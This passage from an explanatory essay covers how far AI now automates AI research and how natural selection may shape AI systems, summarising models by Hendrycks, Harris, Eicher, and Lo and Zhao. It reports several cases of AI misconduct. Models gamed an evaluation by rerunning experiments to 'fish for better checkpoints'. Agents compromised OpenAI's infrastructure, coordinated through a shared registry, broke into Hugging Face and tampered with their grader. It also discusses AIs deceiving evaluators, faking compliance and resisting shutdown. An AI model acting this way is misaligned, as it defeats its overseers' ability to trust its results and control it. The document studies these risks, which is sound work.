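However, AIs do lose some of what they learn, much as humans do when they die. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4, which won't remember it in a new conversation. Developers now recover some of these losses by training on successful attempts and letting agents keep notes. A system that could permanently and cheaply learn from all its work might still improve a great deal, so Pope's claim that AI training leaves no comparable waste to recover seems less certain than his calculations suggest. Nobody knows yet whether the gain would be closer to 10 times or 100,000 times.

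### How much AI research AI does

The other route Pope allowed, AIs contributing to AI research, is now a normal part of work at the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that in March 2024 the company's models could complete software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. This rose to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

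Anthropic later used Claude models to rate how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February to about 26 per cent in August. The ratings covered hundreds of kinds of task, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's abilities jumped, because steady improvement can push many tasks over the same threshold at about the same time.

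OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Until June 2026, its AI agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every human working day. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI points out that the tasks AI can't do will increasingly limit the pace. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

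$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

If AI does 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, research speeds up about 5.3 times. Doing that 90 per cent instantly would speed it up only 10 times. If AI did 99 per cent of the work, the limit would be 100 times, so automating the last few tasks could bring a sudden acceleration of the kind Pope described. By his estimate, it would still be far smaller than the human jump, and a shortage of computing power might prevent it.

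An independent test in late 2026 found that AI was not close to doing all of AI research and development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked them to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. After adjusting for training time, the better of the two achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until one scored well by chance, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably memorised the paper did not match its result either. The test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better on it than models would have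 a year earlier.

These results support Pope's forecast that abilities would grow unevenly. Anthropic's models can measure every attempt when asked to speed up a small training program, and their average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Choosing a worthwhile research question remains much harder for them, though their judgement is improving too. Anthropic asked its models to suggest the next step in 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude model with access to each session's outcome rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's 51 per cent of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

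Pope has been mostly right about speed so far. Progress has been extremely fast but has not yet resembled a jump by a factor of thousands. Mowshowitz, however, thinks that going from AI researchers to vast superintelligence within a few years would still be "a sharp enough left turn", given that industrial civilisation took centuries to develop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts who met in July 2025 also disagreed about how far AI companies could automate their research.

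### Whether alignment methods carried over

Pope also predicted that developers could experiment with fast progress and manage it as it happened. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI had to try this after it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company could clearly still intervene, but when further restrictions on a model called Astra cut its share of computing power in August, researchers used about 85 per cent of the freed capacity to work on other models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was meanwhile asking companies to slow down and calling for mandatory safety rules.

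Pope's forecast about alignment has a more mixed record. He compared eight alignment methods with eleven recent advances in ability and expected no advance to make any method useless, though some would need adjusting. His main exception was methods that examine a model's internal structure. Developers still use reinforcement learning from human feedback on models far more capable than those of 2023. But Anthropic's safety training on conversations did not fully carry over when its models began working as agents, and the company had to add broader material.

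In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

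Pope's forecast was about whether developers can use an old method on a new model, whereas Soares worries about whether a single system will stay aligned as it becomes far more capable. Developers can train and test each new model before releasing it, so success with one model after another doesn't show what would happen with the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which would learn continually by itself. Soares says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds and only hopes he would recognise them. It is therefore hard to say how much the good behaviour of 2026's models should count against his view.

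Even steady progress could make alignment harder if AI research moves faster than safety work. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that faster research may leave too little time to measure new abilities and test safeguards. It also notes that as AIs do more of the research, each generation has more influence on the next. A fault that a model passes to its successor could then spread without any sudden jump in ability.

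## Selection that acts on AI systems after they are built

When a model helps build its successor, the successor may inherit its faults. If companies then copy that successor more than its rivals, the faults spread, and a biologist could fairly call this natural selection. Several writers expect such selection to shape AI whatever happens during training. Their argument depends on whether AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions (variation, inheritance and unequal copying), not on how closely training resembles evolution.

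### What AI systems pass on

Selection needs variation, but a company that serves a model to millions of people runs many identical copies of it. Variation comes from companies training different models and from customers fine-tuning those models, which means training them a little further for a particular job. People and agents also write prompts and reuse the ones that succeed.

| | What varies | What later versions inherit | What decides the number of copies |
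|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Design, data and parameters | Methods and data, sometimes the outputs of older models | Choices by developers and customers |
| Fine-tuned versions | Changes from the extra training | Most of the original model | Choices by developers and users |
| Prompts and agents' notes | Wording | The text, exact or edited | Choices by people and other agents |
| Agents that copy themselves without permission | Whatever changes along the way | Parameters, code and notes | Access to computers, and whether anyone deletes the copies |

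A new AI model can inherit traits from earlier models even when it is trained from scratch. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that a company training such a model still reuses the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Price's equation requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, however the resemblance arises.

In this minimal sense, selection already acts on models, fine-tuned versions and prompts, as it does on web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft built its replacement on Chrome's underlying technology. Nobody expects browsers to turn against us, so meeting the conditions for selection is not alarming in itself.

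How much selection can do depends on how much variation there is. In the simplest case, with no new variants, average fitness $\bar f$ rises in one generation by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}.$$

Suppose half of all agents are of a kind that leaves 1.2 copies each, and the other half are of a kind that leaves 1. The average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in the next generation. If all the agents left the same number of copies, the average would not rise.

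### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition pressures companies and armies to use the most effective systems. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Some developers may well build altruistic AIs, but he expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

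Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, even though it knows nothing about genes. Similarly, an AI that begs its owner not to switch it off may last longer than one that doesn't, whether or not it feels anything. Hendrycks therefore doesn't need to show that AIs will have goals.

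Several traits could spread this way. People adopt AIs that are useful, but also ones that merely seem useful. A company will probably keep an AI that is built into its daily operations over one it can easily switch off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" also has more options than one told never to break it.

Selection favours the AI agents that do best in their surroundings, and legislators can change those surroundings. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company $100,000 and carries a 10 per cent chance of a fine. A $500,000 fine costs $50,000 on average, so an agent that takes the shortcut is more profitable than one that obeys the law. If the fine is $2 million, it costs $200,000 on average, and the law-abiding agent is more profitable. Hendrycks recommends regulation along with work on AIs' motivations, but he thinks people may act too late, once they depend on these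 systems as heavily as they now depend on the internet.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection acts on AI systems even though people choose which ones to copy. He reasons that competition determines most of those choices, because a firm that prefers a safer but weaker system loses business. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

### Whether selection would defeat any built-in control

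Remmelt Ellen, following the writer Forrest Landry, makes a stronger claim about an AI that maintains itself and the mines, power plants and chip factories it depends on, without people. Ellen argues that selection is a feature of the physical world, whereas programmers often think of evolution as a slow algorithm that a better one could replace. Any stable arrangement in such an AI's software or hardware has effects, and some of these effects help the arrangement last or multiply. Arrangements whose effects do this will become more common, whatever the designers wanted.

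Ellen argues that having one unified AI instead of many competing ones would not help, because even a single AI is a population of parts. Those parts need conditions very different from the ones people need. Making chips, for example, involves melting silicon at about 1,400 °C. Over time, the AI's effects on the world would come to suit its hardware and kill us. A control system built into the AI could track only some of the parts' effects, while selection responds to all of them.

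Ellen is right that nobody can stop selection while parts vary and multiply, but it doesn't follow that selection overcomes everything that opposes it.

Computers can copy software far more exactly than cells copy DNA. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate of at most about one in ten billion for each DNA letter copied. In a genome of 3 billion letters, that allows an error in roughly every third copy. A computer can calculate a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if any part of a file does, and discard copies whose checksum doesn't match the original's. With a checksum of 256 binary digits, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in $10^{77}$ of passing. Random mutation could therefore practically disappear from an AI's software.

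Ellen accepts that computers easily correct copying errors, but expects most new variants to come from the AI's own learning. A checksum doesn't prevent those variants, because the AI is supposed to change when it learns. Hardware also varies, but a worn chip doesn't produce more worn chips, because the factory makes its replacement from the stored design. A physical variant could spread only if it affected what the factory makes next.

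Suppose some variant does this and gains an advantage $a$ in each production cycle, while inspections remove a fraction $d$ of its copies. Its numbers are multiplied each cycle by

$$(1+a)(1-d).$$

If the variant has an advantage of 5 per cent and inspections catch 10 per cent, its numbers are multiplied by 0.945 each cycle, and after 50 cycles only about 6 per cent of the original number remain. With the same advantage but inspections that catch only 1 per cent, the variant becomes about seven times as common over the same period.

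Some variants would presumably escape every inspection, and given unlimited time they would spread. So Ellen's argument is a reasonable warning against expecting a self-maintaining AI to stay for ever as its makers left it. But it gives no estimate of how long control would last. Cells in the human body also vary, multiply and pass on mutations, and selection among them can produce cancer. The body's defences eventually fail for many people, but most reach 60 without cancer.

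### Domesticated and feral AIs

Ellen's scenario leaves out people, who for now decide which AIs to build and copy. Boudry and Friederich think these choices undermine Hendrycks's conclusion as well. They agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but so do dogs, and people have bred many dogs to be gentle. In their view, Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for unguided selection.

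Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In a clear case, there are many small variations, offspring inherit faithfully from one or two parents, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. AI development differs because companies borrow ideas from all their competitors, so a new system can inherit from many earlier ones. Engineers also sometimes replace a whole design instead of adjusting it. Above all, they have some idea of what a change will do, and they select for what they want. The more intelligent agents direct the process, the less reason we have to expect AI systems to develop the traits of wild animals. Boudry and Friederich add that this would also be true of superintelligent AIs that planned their own improvements.

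Hendrycks would say that competition takes the choice away from people. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation, where competing airlines became much safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious failures in Pan Am's security, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

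These examples are good evidence that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous. But plane crashes are public and kill the customers, whereas an AI that flatters its users, or does its job by harming strangers, may leave the buyer satisfied. Poultry breeders who selected hens by counting eggs ended up with bullying hens they didn't want. Boudry and Friederich accept that modern AI systems are unusually opaque, and compare this with traditional plant breeding, which sometimes produced poisonous potatoes for reasons nobody understood. Breeders could throw those potatoes away, but that only works for faults people notice, and people would fail to notice, or even like, several of the traits on Hendrycks's list.

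One objection to the comparison with dogs is that an intelligent AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what selection was supposed to explain. Their reply answers the objection about scheming AIs but not Hendrycks's broader version, in which a model that happens to seem more helpful than it is will be copied more, even if it never had a motive to hide anything.

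By the usual definition, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, which doesn't make it safe. Some breeders select dogs for aggression, and armies could likewise select AI weapons for deadliness. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power, Boudry and Friederich would call them feral and would expect roughly what Hendrycks expects. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what selection will do while people still control the copying.

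### When deception adds to fitness

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) called Hendrycks a serious person but questioned why he put so much weight on a purely verbal argument. It asked for a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. Researchers produced several such models in 2026.

Harris uses an endlessly branching tree to represent AIs that design their successors, and no design in it recurs. People can't control what an AI designs, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, which Harris treats as the AI's fitness.

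Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Suppose one AI leaves three copies but designs successors that leave only one each, while another leaves two and so do all its descendants. After ten generations, the first family has 3 members and the second has 1,024. Long-run success depends on how well a whole line of descendants grows.

Harris adds two assumptions to guarantee that average fitness approaches the highest level the AIs can reach. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only reproduces itself unchanged. Exact copying prevents random drift, but here it also makes selection more effective, because the population never loses a design that did well.

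The result about deception follows from this. Suppose evaluators award an AI up to 10 points for real ability, and it can trick them into awarding up to 3 more. Only an AI with all 13 points has the highest fitness, so selection pushes both ability and deception to their limits. Harris assumes that the two contributions add up and evolve independently. The result might not hold if deceptive AIs designed worse successors, or if evaluators caught and penalised them. Harris does not estimate how much deception helps real systems.

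He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing specifically from fooling people. The model leaves out communication between AIs, any adjustment to what people or other AIs do, and designs that combine parts of several earlier ones. It also gives no protection against rare disasters, since one bad system may be able to cause a catastrophe even if nearly all the AIs end up close to the best possible fitness.

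### Alignment tests as a form of selection

Developers also select models by testing whether they behave well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this with populations of very simple artificial models. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it looks on a test and another for how much good it really does. Models that score better on the test leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good but does harm, so deception here does not require intent.

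If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two numbers, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

This figure is 25 per cent when looks and effects are unrelated, about 10 per cent when $\rho = 0.8$, and zero when they match perfectly. In the simplest simulation, selection by an uninformative test raised the figure from 25 to about 35 per cent.

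Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters, one helpful, one neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, about 32 per cent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Part of that rise may come from how Eicher counted, since the neutral cluster probably also contained many beliefs that scored well and did slight harm.

Gradually improving the evaluators so that test results tracked real effects more closely cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered the models' scores. Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the population's real value when used alone. Doing both in a population whose beliefs also mutated worked best. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 percentage points and real value rose, while scores stayed about level.

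Eicher concludes that these three methods have to work together. That may be right, but the simulations did not test them in pairs, so they can't show that all three are necessary. Eicher also treats the lower scores under better evaluators as an economic cost, but a lower score on a more accurate test is a loss to the company selling the model and not obviously to anyone else.

These simulations illustrate how a test can preserve harm that it fails to detect. None of their numbers come from real language models, so the percentages don't indicate how deceptive such models are. The simulated beliefs are also independent of one another, and most keep the same value throughout.

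### Help for the AIs that help people

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology consider AIs that can either help people, and copy themselves less as a result, or use all their resources to copy themselves. Copies of one AI share parameters and infrastructure, so they can fail together, and people then restore some of them. If people mainly restore the AIs that have helped them, helping works as a kind of insurance against such failures.

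Let $p$ be the chance of such a failure in each AI generation, and $c$ the share of its resources that an AI gives up by helping. People restore a helpful AI with probability $s$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$. Finally, $h$ is the AI's ability to recover by itself, divided by people's ability to restore it. The share of copies that selection makes helpful is then

$$\frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s+h}{2s-1},$$

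or zero if this is negative, and one if it exceeds one.

Suppose a failure has a 2 per cent chance and helping takes 10 per cent of resources. If people never restore the wrong AIs, and AIs can't recover alone, 20 per cent of the copies help. The share falls to about 8 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy, and to zero below about 86 per cent accuracy. Even with perfect accuracy, helping disappears once AIs can recover by themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them.

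The conditions that favour helping can also weaken. As AIs multiply, people have less help to offer each one. Evaluating AIs takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefit, people who leave the work to others do better. In one set of simulations, at least 32 per cent of the AIs had to help for people to survive in the long run. Across 1,000 runs with the same starting conditions but different sequences of failures, the share of AIs that helped rose above that level in time in 52 per cent of runs.

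Punishment doesn't reliably solve the problem. Penalties that are too mild leave AIs serving themselves, and penalties that are too strong select for AIs that fake compliance or evade control. Any good behaviour they produce may fade once the penalties end. In this model, however, AIs that can't recover from failures without people can't drive people to extinction, because each failure does more damage to the AIs when fewer people are left to restore them.

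Most of these discouraging results assume that people help AIs only after failures. Lo and Zhao also show that selection makes every copy helpful if rewards in ordinary times are large enough. If people identify helpful AIs with 90 per cent accuracy and being helpful reduces an AI's output by 10 per cent, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of its normal output is enough. Paying customers already reward AIs in ordinary times, so this case seems at least as relevant as rescue after a disaster. However, customers would have to reward what is good for people in general, not just for themselves. Lo and Zhao also assume, but do not measure, that helpful AIs make the human population grow and unhelpful ones make it shrink.

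### Choosing between the task and the rules

In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test found a shared software registry and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from this incident, though the researchers note that it doesn't show how the agents came to behave this way. They study how selection affects the choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct.

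Suppose that in 80 per cent of generations the environment rewards finishing the task, and in the other 20 per cent it rewards obeying the rule. All copies of an agent face the same situation, and those that choose wrongly leave no descendants. If every copy always chooses the task, the whole family dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a fraction $q$ choose the task, the family's long-run growth is proportional to

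$$q^{0.8}(1-q)^{0.2},$$

which is highest at $q = 0.8$. Each copy then earns the reward only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that always chooses the task, but the family survives.

An agent could make this choice by giving the task and the rule fixed weights, but a valuable enough task will outweigh any rule. Suppose the agent chooses the task over the rule with probability $1/(1+e^{5-v})$, where $v$ is the task's value. It breaks the rule about 5 per cent of the time when $v = 2$ and more than 99 per cent of the time when $v = 10$, even if people never reward breaking it.

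Brennan, Lo and Zhao prefer an agent that keeps count of what its environment has rewarded in each kind of situation. With enough experience, its choices come to match those rewards, a process the researchers call socialisation when people supply the rewards. Later training can undo it. Suppose people have rewarded an agent 90 times for following a rule and 10 times for breaking it to complete a task, and the agent chooses in the same proportions. If later training rewards only the task, the agent breaks the rule 25 per cent of the time after 20 rounds and half the time after 80. With ten times as much experience of human rewards, it takes 800 rounds to reach half. An agent that forgets old experience changes faster.

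A fixed prohibition is safer when a single violation would be disastrous, although experience can't correct the rule if it turns out to be wrong. Brennan and colleagues tested some of these ideas on small neural networks, which is only weak evidence about language models. Their socialised agents also learn to do whatever people actually reward, even if that is flattery.

The advantage of mixing the two choices depends on the assumption that every copy that chooses wrongly leaves no descendants. Developers who see a model misbehave can retrain it instead of deleting its whole family. Under this milder selection, the best mixture can be different.
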